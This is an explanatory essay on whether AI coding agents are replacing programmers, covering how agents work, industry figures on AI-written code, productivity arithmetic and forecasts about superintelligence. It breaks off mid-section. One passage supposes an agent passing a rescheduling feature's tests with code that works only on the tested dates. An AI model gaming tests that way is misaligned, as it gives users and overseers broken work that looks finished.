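# Whether AI is replacing programmers, and what that says about how near superintelligence is

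## What programmers do and how AI coding tools work

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do and then designing, writing, checking, releasing and maintaining it. AI systems now write much of the code. Some people expect programmers to lose their jobs to AI, some expect them to end up directing it, and some expect demand for engineers to last. Because programming is hard, some people also see its automation as a sign that superintelligence is close. Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

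AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives two good reasons to watch programmers rather than, say, accountants or nurses. AI's abilities are furthest along in software engineering, and very few regulations stand in the way of using them there. Nurses need a licence, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the US government's guide to the occupation, lists a bachelor's degree as the usual way into software development and mentions no licence. Software in aircraft and medical devices is an exception, since regulators examine it.

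Code also suits the technology. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) attributes AI's early start in programming to the strict structure of code and the large amount of it available for training. Much of programming also consists of checkable tasks, whose results a machine can judge right or wrong by running the program against a set of tests, while a marketing plan can't be checked automatically in this way.

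### One feature, from request to maintenance

Suppose a company sells appointment software to dental clinics, and one clinic wants patients to be able to reschedule online instead of phoning the front desk.

The request goes first to a product manager, who decides what the product should do, for whom and in what order. She considers whether other clinics want the feature, whether any would pay for it or leave for a competitor without it, and whether it matters more than the billing work the team had planned for the spring. If she approves it, she and an engineer write a specification. They have to decide how late a patient may move an appointment, whether the clinic must approve the change, and what should happen when two patients pick the same free slot at the same time. The clinic will have a view on late changes, but it has probably never thought about two patients choosing the same slot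 at once.

The next step is design. A product designer plans the screens, and an engineer works out which parts of the existing program have to change, where to store the new information and how the pieces will fit together. The team splits the work into issues, each a written description of one job, and engineers take them on.

An engineer who takes an issue creates a branch, a separate line of the code where she can work without affecting her colleagues. There she writes the code and its tests, which are small programs that check whether the main one works correctly. As she works, she records commits, which are sets of related changes with a short description that she or anyone else can later undo. When she thinks the work is finished, she opens a pull request, which asks others to check her changes before they are added to the main program. According to *About pull requests*, a guide from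 GitHub, a platform where many programmers share their code, reviewers see her explanation, the history of commits, every line that changed, and the results of automated checks such as tests and security scans.

The next step is code review. Another engineer reads the changes, comments on particular lines, asks for corrections and approves the result, which then merges into the main program. A good reviewer looks for problems the automated checks miss. For example, code that lets patients move each other's appointments may pass every test if nobody thought to test for that.

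Clinics still can't use the feature until the company releases it in a numbered version of the program, with a list of what changed. At many companies, specialist testers try the software before and after the release. Engineers then maintain the feature for as long as anyone uses it. A clinic near a time-zone border may report appointments that are an hour off, or the calendar may stop working on a new phone, and an engineer has to find out why.

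Writing code is only one stage of this work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it is "not their primary responsibility" for developers, and counts developers separately from computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design. The bureau notes that some developers do write the code themselves, and in everyday speech people don't distinguish between the two jobs. The argument about AI and "programmers" is mostly about the developer's wider job.

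Engineers also talk to customers and question requirements, as product managers do, but the two roles are responsible for different risks. *Product Model Competencies*, a guide from the Silicon Valley Product Group (SVPG), which advises companies on product work, divides the risks of a new product among three people. The product manager is responsible for value (whether customers will buy it or choose to use it) and viability (whether the company can legally and profitably sell and support it). The designer is responsible for usability, and the lead engineer for feasibility (whether the team can build it with the people, time and technology it has). Under this division, the product manager has failed if the rescheduling feature works but no clinic wants it, and the engineer has failed if clinics want it but it keeps crashing. The guide describes how SVPG thinks teams should work, and SVPG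 acknowledges that one person sometimes covers several of the roles.

Engineers often have formal training in computer science, while product managers come from a wider range of fields, including business and psychology, according to *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a study of product managers at Microsoft. Product managers write business cases and roadmaps, which set out what to build and when, but they usually write none of the product's code.

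### Three generations of tools

Programmers have automated parts of their own work since the 1950s, but tools that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came into wide use only in 2022. Demirer and colleagues sort these tools into three generations.

GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2022, brought autocomplete. It proposes the next piece of code as the developer types, and she accepts it or keeps typing. She still decides where everything goes. After ChatGPT appeared that November, developers also described problems to the chatbot and copied its answers into their own files by hand.

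Coding agents that work alongside the developer began to spread in early 2025. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task, reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it, so nobody has to copy anything. For example, the developer asks for a button that moves an appointment, watches the agent work through several files, approves or rejects its changes and decides what goes into the project. Demirer and colleagues call such agents synchronous because the developer supervises them as they work.

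Agents that work alone take an assignment and report back when they have finished. GitHub introduced one in May 2025, and a developer can assign it an issue as she would to a colleague. According to Microsoft's training guide *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent creates its own branch, opens a draft pull request and starts work on a remote machine. It adds commits as it goes, then posts a notice that it has finished and asks for a review. The tasks listed in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* include fixing bugs, adding modest features, extending tests and updating documentation.

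Since nobody has to watch an agent of this kind, a developer can run several at once. Michael Truell's *The third era of AI software development*, a post from the toolmaker Cursor, divides this history into the same three stages and adds that the developer stops guiding each line of code and instead defines the problem and sets the criteria for review. Truell had a commercial interest, as Cursor had launched its own cloud agents the day before.

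The distinction between agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone has since blurred. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the practical difference is how complex the task is and how closely the developer supervises it. The generations of tools differ more clearly in how many of the steps toward a release the AI does itself. Autocomplete writes only lines of code. An agent working alongside a developer writes whole files and can help with commits and pull requests by summarizing the changes. An agent working alone produces the commits and pull requests itself. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, none of these tools takes part in the release.

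### Inside a coding agent

A coding agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot change anything on a computer by itself. The harness is a program that runs commands, edits files and passes the results back to the model. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the example of Claude Fable 5, a model that runs inside the Claude Code harness.

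Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness and the model work together in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the developer's request, general instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to display a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model replies with a final message. For the rescheduling feature, a run might go as follows.

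1. The agent searches the project for files that deal with appointments and reads the ones that look relevant.
2. It writes a plan: add a rule about late changes, add a button, add tests. Codex has a tool for keeping such a plan up to date. Claude Code has a setting in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan but leaves the source files alone.
3. It edits the files.
4. The model asks for the tests, the harness runs them, and a line such as "2 failed, 14 passed" joins the prompt.
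5. The model uses the error messages to work out what went wrong, changes the code again and asks for another run of the tests.
6. Once the tests pass, the model writes a short message about what it has done, and control returns to the developer.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* summarizes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The developer can stop the agent at any point or type a correction that takes effect before its next step. She also chooses how much the agent may do without permission. In one setting, it asks before editing a file or running a command. In another, a separate classifier reviews most of its actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. The harness copies each file before the agent edits it, so a bad edit is easy to undo, but it doesn't copy databases or live websites.

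A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and on a long job every file and test result uses some of it up. When space runs short, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For example, if a developer says at the start that the agent must never touch the billing code, that instruction may be gone some hours later. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

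The newest arrangements wrap this loop in larger ones. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts them by what the developer hands over. In a goal-based loop, she hands over the decision about when to stop. For example, she might tell the agent to get a web page's quality score to 90 or above and to give up after five tries. Whenever the agent tries to finish, a second model checks the score and sends it back to work if the page still falls short. Goals with a number or a test work best because they give the second model something definite to check, unlike "make the page less frightening for nervous patients." Other loops start on a schedule or when a bug report comes in, with nobody present.

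### What "replace" can mean

People who say that AI is replacing programmers may mean that it does some of programmers' tasks, changes their job, or eliminates the occupation. Evidence for one of these claims may do very little to support the others.

Demirer and colleagues define three degrees to which AI can do a task. AI augments a task when a person still does the work but gets more done per hour, as with autocomplete. It partially automates a task when it produces the work but somebody must review the result before it can be used. Usable output is then min(*a*, *φh*), the smaller of the two amounts, where *a* is what the AI produces, *h* is the time people spend on review, and *φ* is how much AI work they can review per unit of time. If agents open twenty pull requests a day and the team can review five, the team can use only five. Full automation is the limit in which *φ* grows without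 bound and nobody needs to review anything.

A job can change a great deal without disappearing. If agents write the code for the rescheduling feature, the engineer may spend her day on specification and review, making her work more like the product manager's. That change alone doesn't show whether the company will want more engineers like her or fewer.

Replacement in the strict sense means that an occupation vanishes or loses most of its jobs. The economist James Bessen examined the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and, as Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports, found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Telegraph operators also vanished, but *AI as Normal Technology* classes them separately because new technology made the job itself obsolete. Bessen's count leaves out occupations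 that shrank but survived, such as telephone operators, who lost most of their work to automatic switching. Work can also pass to other people with better tools. Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) found that occupations that use computers take the place of others.

Official statistics count computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations. If every programmer became a developer, the number of programmers would fall to zero even though nobody had lost a job.

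## How much code AI now writes

Any figure for the share of code that AI writes depends on what is counted. For example, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an essay from October 2025, disputed a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. By the essay's estimate, AI had written about half of the lines that Anthropic merged. The share came close to 90% only if the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that run once.

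Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The 80% covers lines merged to production, meaning the code behind the company's products and systems. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments. If anything, the 80% is too low, because Anthropic's tracing system misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary programs that generate code automatically.

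The OpenAI figure covers only individual engineers. In January 2026, engineers there and at Anthropic said that AI wrote 100% of their own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). One of them was Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who hadn't written any code for more than two months. He probably uses the coding agent he builds more than most of his colleagues do, so his figure doesn't show how much of the whole company's code AI writes.

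Google has given figures for longer. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the AI share of its new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. In June 2025, when the figure was around 30%, chief executive Sundar Pichai described it on a podcast as code that "uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is," according to a transcript on Amplenote. Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) described the 75% as code that was "AI-generated and approved by engineers." The first description fits accepted autocomplete and the second sounds more like finished work from an agent, so part of the rise may come from a change in what Google counts.

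In October 2026 Pichai said that the AI-written share of code was no longer relevant and that Google tracks productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*. Some Google employees had already joked on an internal message board about how badly the company's AI writes code, as 404 Media reported in *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026). The jokes are consistent with the 75% figure, since an engineer can accept a lot of AI code and still resent having to fix it.

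Figures from other companies are older or less precise. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI wrote up to 30% of the company's code, according to 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, but the tools have changed too much since then for that figure to describe Microsoft today. Meta's target for 2026 is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit, according to *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI Generated*. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said in April 2026 that AI generated 65% of its new code. According to AI as Normal Technology, its chief executive gave that figure while announcing layoffs that he blamed mainly on AI, so he had a reason to want it to sound large. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have a similar reason because they sell coding tools. Outsiders can't check any of these figures because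 most of the code is private.

### Measures from outside the companies

Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share that AI wrote outright is probably lower, because developers might count a function they wrote themselves and had AI tidy up as assisted. The estimate may also be out of date, since the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from half to three-quarters in the months around the end of 2025. EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

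Open-source code is easier to study because anyone can read it. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 public GitHub projects for traces of coding agents. It excluded copies of other projects and included only projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months.

Agents leave several kinds of traces. Many read their standing instructions from a file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md. Many also list themselves as co-authors of their commits, and some work on branches with recognizable names. The researchers compiled nearly 200 such signs for 63 agents. They checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand and found that about 1% or fewer were clear mistakes.

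The lower estimate of 28,418 projects, or 22.2%, combines two groups. On February 21, 2026, 15,467 projects either contained agent files or had instructions to keep such files out of the shared copy. Another 12,951 had no sign of these files but had commits that bore an agent's mark.

For the higher estimate, Robbes and colleagues estimated how many adopters a search of commits would miss. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had marked commits. If marked commits reveal the same fraction of adopters among projects without agent files, the 12,951 found there represent about 21,220 adopters (12,951/0.61), and total adoption is 28.7%. The researchers call this a very rough approximation because it depends on projects where agents leave no visible trace.

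Both estimates could be too low. Developers can switch off the signature in Claude Code, Codex doesn't sign its commits, and some people check an agent's work and commit it under their own names. Companies probably use agents more than open-source projects do, because employers often pay for agents that volunteers would have to buy themselves.

The estimates could also be too high, because a single trace is enough to count a project as an adopter, even an instruction file left over from an experiment that the developers gave up months ago. Robbes and colleagues checked 500 projects whose share of marked commits had fallen to zero. In half of them, somebody had added or changed an agent file after the fall, which suggests that the developers had not stopped using agents. The researchers think the count is more likely too low than too high, and this evidence supports them on the number of adopters.

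The 22% adoption figure counts projects, many of which use agents lightly. Among projects with marked commits, agents made a median of 6.7% of commits since adoption. Hidden agent work makes that figure too low as well, but a project can clearly count toward the 22% while people still write most of it. Measures of projects and measures of code can also differ widely within one company. In February, only 9.9% of the 629 public Google projects in the sample contained agent files, two months before Pichai gave his 75% figure. Both numbers can be right, since the first counts public projects with a certain kind of file and the second counts new code across the company.

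Adoption of agents is rising quickly. Robbes and colleagues estimated it at 31.6% to 38.2% in their larger sample by the end of May 2026. When they ran the same search on 12,794 projects started between late August 2025 and early April 2026, the estimate was 72% to 76%. The new projects are a better guide to how people now begin work, because the larger sample includes many projects whose developers formed their habits before agents existed.

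### Why a share of code is not a share of work

The AI share of code can rise even if people don't write any less. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an agent starts adding 400 more, the AI share rises to 80% even though she writes as much as before. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining fifth would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers at Anthropic probably do type less than they used to, since some say they have stopped altogether and part of the remaining fifth is generated automatically, but the 80% share alone doesn't show this.

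AI commits also tend to be longer. In the GitHub study, the median commit with an agent's mark added 31 lines and the median human commit added 11. If a team made ten commits of each kind at those sizes, AI would account for half of the commits but 74% of the added lines.

Some of that difference comes from the kind of work people give to agents. Robbes and colleagues sorted 790 of Claude Code's commits by purpose and found that 36% added features, while 7% were chores such as updating build scripts. In an earlier study of human commits, 17% added features and 31% were chores. A new feature usually needs more lines than a chore, so the longer commits don't prove that AI writes wordy code. The researchers also warn that developers may soon delete many of the added lines, in which case those lines would inflate the count without improving the program.

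Some lines of code are also worth more than others. An engineer at the dental software company might spend a day finding out why one clinic's appointments are an hour off, then fix the problem by changing one line. An agent might write 500 lines of routine tests that same day. Measured in lines, the agent did nearly all of the work. Anthropic accepts the general point and calls its own eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

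People also work on code they didn't type. Somebody has to specify what the agent should build, read the result, and send it back or repair it. A commit that lists an agent as co-author may have had almost no human attention, or an engineer may have rewritten much of it. "Written by AI" has no standard definition that separates these cases. Anthropic uses it for merged lines that the company can trace to Claude, while Sonar's survey also counts code that was "significantly assisted" by AI.

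Amodei said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers," according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). He said these engineers edit, write the hardest 10% or supervise a group of AI models.

### How much faster the whole job gets

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

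1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI makes it five times as fast. Coding then takes 6% of the old time, and the other 70% of the job takes as long as before. The whole job takes 76% of the old time, so the engineer finishes it about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76). Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the engineer would finish only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7).

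The 30% is an assumption, and one measured figure is lower. Mozannar and colleagues, cited by Robbes and colleagues, observed developers using GitHub Copilot and found that they spent 14% of their time writing new code. With 14% in the formula, making coding five times faster speeds up the job by a factor of only about 1.13.

The same developers spent 22% of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions, a task that didn't exist before the tool. The simple formula leaves out this new work. If checking takes up a fraction *c* of the old working time, the factor becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* + *c*). In the example with 30%, the gain disappears once *c* reaches 0.24. But those developers used an earlier kind of tool, and people who hand whole tasks to agents may divide their time quite differently.

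Amdahl's law can also understate how useful AI is if *p* covers only writing code, because agents now run tests and track down faults too. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. To make a job four times faster, AI has to remove at least 75% of the time it takes, which is far more than anyone in these examples spends writing code. Either AI was also speeding up much of the rest of the job or the employees were overestimating, and probably both. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, but it also describes Claude taking two hours to trace a crash that would normally have taken an engineer two to three days.

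The formula also assumes that engineers do the same mix of work as before, only faster. Anthropic says its staff also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Those fixes therefore added to the company's output but didn't save anyone four years of work.

As coding gets faster, speeding it up further matters less. In the first example, coding takes up only 8% of the engineer's working time after the fivefold speed-up, and making it ten times faster instead of five would raise the overall factor only from 1.32 to 1.37. Larger gains have to come from the rest of the job. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

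## The case that AI will soon replace programmers

People who expect AI to replace programmers know that engineers do much more than write code, but they expect AI to take over the rest of the job too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), Amodei said that once AI wrote nearly all the code, programmers would still have to specify what the program should do, make the main design decisions, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as such work remained, but he expected that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems."

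Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing company OthersideAI, says AI has already taken over the technical part of his own job. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), he describes telling an AI what app he wants, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to find it finished. He says the AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons and fixes any problems it finds. Shumer expects the same to happen in law, finance, medicine and most other work done on a screen. His essay had 65 million views within about two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a critical reply. His example is a new app that he wanted for himself and could judge by using. Adding a feature to the dental company's software is a different job, because the program already contains years of other people's code and clinics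 depend on it every day.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, thinks engineers still have to understand the principles behind their programs, but he predicts that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter." He compares the change to what the printing press did to scribes (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei complains that people often mistake his forecasts about code for forecasts about jobs. Early in 2026, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a list of milestones that he considers very different from one another, published in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*:

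1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers have today. Engineers may still have work at this point, for instance managing the AI.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Only the last of these is replacement in the strict sense. Amodei told Patel he thinks it will happen.

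### The argument in steps

Amodei, Shumer and others emphasize different points, but together their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The length of the tasks that AI can finish is growing exponentially.
2. AI improves fastest at coding because a computer can check the results.
3. AI labour is cheap, and a company can make as many copies of it as it can afford to run.
4. The work left for engineers also consists of tasks, and AI will learn to do those too.

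The length of tasks an AI can do is usually measured by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the AI completes half the time. Anthropic reports that the horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. A horizon that starts at *H* hours and doubles every *d* months reaches *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every four months from there, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week after about seven months and a 2,000-hour working year after about two and a half years. At the older rate, reaching a working year would take more than four years.

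AI may not need a time horizon of a year to do a year's work. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the research group METR, which measures time horizons, argues on Planned Obsolescence that most long software projects are made up of shorter tasks. It's almost impossible to split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide among people working at the same time. If agents could reliably finish 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others built the parts, and together they could keep making progress on a project of any size.

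Cotra doubts this would fully work. People on a team benefit from understanding the whole project, and it might take two months just to divide six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep much more detailed records than human teams do, so she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

Patel himself argued that a new employee needs months to learn how a company works, while an AI can read all of the company's internal messages in minutes. He also argued that once a company finds a model that does the job well, it can run more copies instead of interviewing more candidates.

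Anthropic reports giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

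### Why training works best on checkable tasks

Companies first train a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. For coding, the reward can come from automatic tests like those engineers write for their own programs.

In a simple version of one common method, the model attempts the same task eight times. The training program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. It then subtracts the average reward of the group from each attempt's reward:

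*A* = *r* − average *r*.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt scores +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The company therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model can do only some of the time.

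Nobody has to read the code during this process, so the company can repeat it millions of times. The company can also train a model on people's opinions, such as which of two specifications is better, but people are slow and expensive and often disagree. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output is verifiable. In the natural sciences, he said, somebody may have to run an experiment to find out whether an answer is right, according to the forum's transcript.

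Amodei told Patel that performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of reinforcement learning. Other companies have published results showing this pattern for mathematics contests, and he said Anthropic sees it on many kinds of tasks. This makes further progress fairly predictable but increasingly expensive. If ten times as much training adds ten points to a test score, the next ten points take a hundred times the original amount. Companies can keep up the pace only if they keep multiplying their spending on training or find cheaper ways to train.

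AI's most impressive software projects have mostly been easy to check. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. A compiler turns code into instructions a computer can run, and engineers can test one on thousands of existing programs with known correct results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reaches a similar conclusion about large, easily checked projects. In February 2026, Cotra thought agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified work of this kind.

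But automatic tests reward only what they measure. If the tests for the dental company's rescheduling feature cover three dates, an agent can pass with code that works only on those three. Automatic tests also can't establish whether clinics want the feature.

### Whether AI will learn the rest of the job

The argument depends most on its last step, that AI will also get good at deciding what tests should check and whether a design makes sense. Even if AI can write any program that comes with good tests, engineers still have to make these decisions, and they give a much weaker training signal than code that can be tested.

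Patel suggested to Amodei that if AI improved only at work that a machine can check, it might not automate even software engineering. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others. He was confident that AI would handle coding from start to finish within one or two years. Over the longer term, he was unsure only about tasks where success is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

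Anthropic has published some evidence of this generalization. In the six months to May 2026, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% on the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, where the engineer wasn't sure what a good answer would look like. Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had several models propose the next step. Its best model in November 2025 proposed a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and a newer model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

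Neither result shows that Claude has better judgment than an engineer. Another copy of Claude did the grading in both cases, and Anthropic chose moments when the human decision left room for improvement. The rise from one model to the next is better evidence, because it suggests that AI is improving even at work that no simple test can score. Anthropic still reports "large performance gaps" in choosing goals. It suspects that AI will close them as it closed earlier gaps, such as being unable to explain why a joke is funny. That may be right, but past successes give little idea of how long closing the remaining gaps would take.

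### How the forecasts have turned out

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code," and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The first deadline passed in September 2025. Even at Google, AI wrote only half of the new code that autumn, so the forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. It may have been closer for frontend code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90% of it.

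Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers. For merged code, his claim conflicts with the estimate of about half in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and Anthropic's own figure was still "more than 80%" eight months after the deadline. The twelve-month forecast was also premature, at both Google and Anthropic. But anyone who had expected AI's share to stay at its early 2025 level would have been much further off than Amodei.

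His next forecast went beyond writing code: on January 20, 2026, he said in Davos that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that did "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. He introduced this with "I think, I don't know," which some of the coverage left out. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* also presented a forecast about tasks as one about the profession.

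The twelve months end on January 20, 2027. "Most" may already be true at Anthropic, depending on how one counts tasks. "All" was not true there in June 2026, when people still set the goals and Claude fell short on about a quarter of the most open-ended tasks. It's unlikely to become true in the few weeks left. Cherny's forecast that many other companies would have Claude write all their code by the end of 2026 is harder to score, because he didn't say how many he meant.

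Other forecasters have worried that their predictions were too cautious. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The best model at the time was at about five hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative." She now guessed that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

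METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests included few tasks that long. In November METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but so far Cotra's January forecast looks only slightly low and her February guess looks much too high. Even in February, she thought expecting AI to fully automate software engineering within the year required an "aggressive read of the evidence."

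Redwood Research, whose blog had also published the essay disputing Amodei's 90% claim, underestimated AI twice in a row. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above its expectations, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. Together these forecasts suggest that Amodei tends to predict changes in how companies use AI too early, and that more cautious forecasters have sometimes been slow to anticipate its abilities.

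### Why programmers still have jobs

Amodei doesn't expect demand for programmers to fall yet, which is his main answer to people who point out that programmers still have jobs. In *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*, he compares programming to chess, where for a time a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone. He said demand for software engineers may even rise during such a phase, "but the period may be very brief." Computers now play better chess without human help, and he expects the same to happen in programming within a few years.

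He also thinks companies need time to adopt AI, even when it works. A developer at a startup can start using Claude Code immediately. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify the cost, and somebody has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Patel called this explanation "cope." He said companies go to the trouble of hiring people all the time, so they would find a way to bring in AI if it could do the same work. Amodei agreed that AI can't yet do everything people can, but insisted that the delays are also real.

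A longer-term objection is that workers have always found new jobs after earlier waves of automation. Shumer answers that displaced factory workers could retrain for office jobs, but AI is improving at whatever office workers might retrain for. Amodei similarly describes AI as a general substitute for human thinking in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He accepts that cheaper production can raise demand and that people can specialize in whatever machines do relatively less well, but he thinks AI may advance too quickly for either to protect workers. He calls lasting job loss across the economy a "decent possibility," which is more cautious than what he told Patel about software engineers.

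Since then Amodei has become more worried about the speed of progress. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He called on companies to slow down, which would presumably delay the replacement of programmers too. In November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

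If demand for engineers can rise before it falls, steady employment in 2026 neither refutes nor supports Amodei's view. He would be wrong if AI did nearly all of today's engineering tasks, companies had had time to adopt it, and they still wanted as many engineers. He gave Patel no date for the 90% fall in demand, so nobody can yet score that forecast as they can his forecasts about code.

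## The case that engineers will become product managers for AI agents

Amodei thinks engineers may manage AI for a while before demand for them collapses. Others expect managing AI to become the profession's lasting work. They think engineers will stop writing code but still decide what agents should build and whether the result is good enough, much as a product manager directs a team without programming.

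### Who would direct the agents

In the most cautious version of this view, engineers keep their jobs but their daily work changes. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang of OpenAI described building ChatGPT's advertising product with agents and no human-written code, and called engineers managers of agents. *The supervisor class* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes developers who run a team of agents that specialize in frontend code, testing or security reviews. Shrivastava works for Salesforce. Both Salesforce and OpenAI sell agents, so they benefit if engineers come to see themselves as managers of agents.

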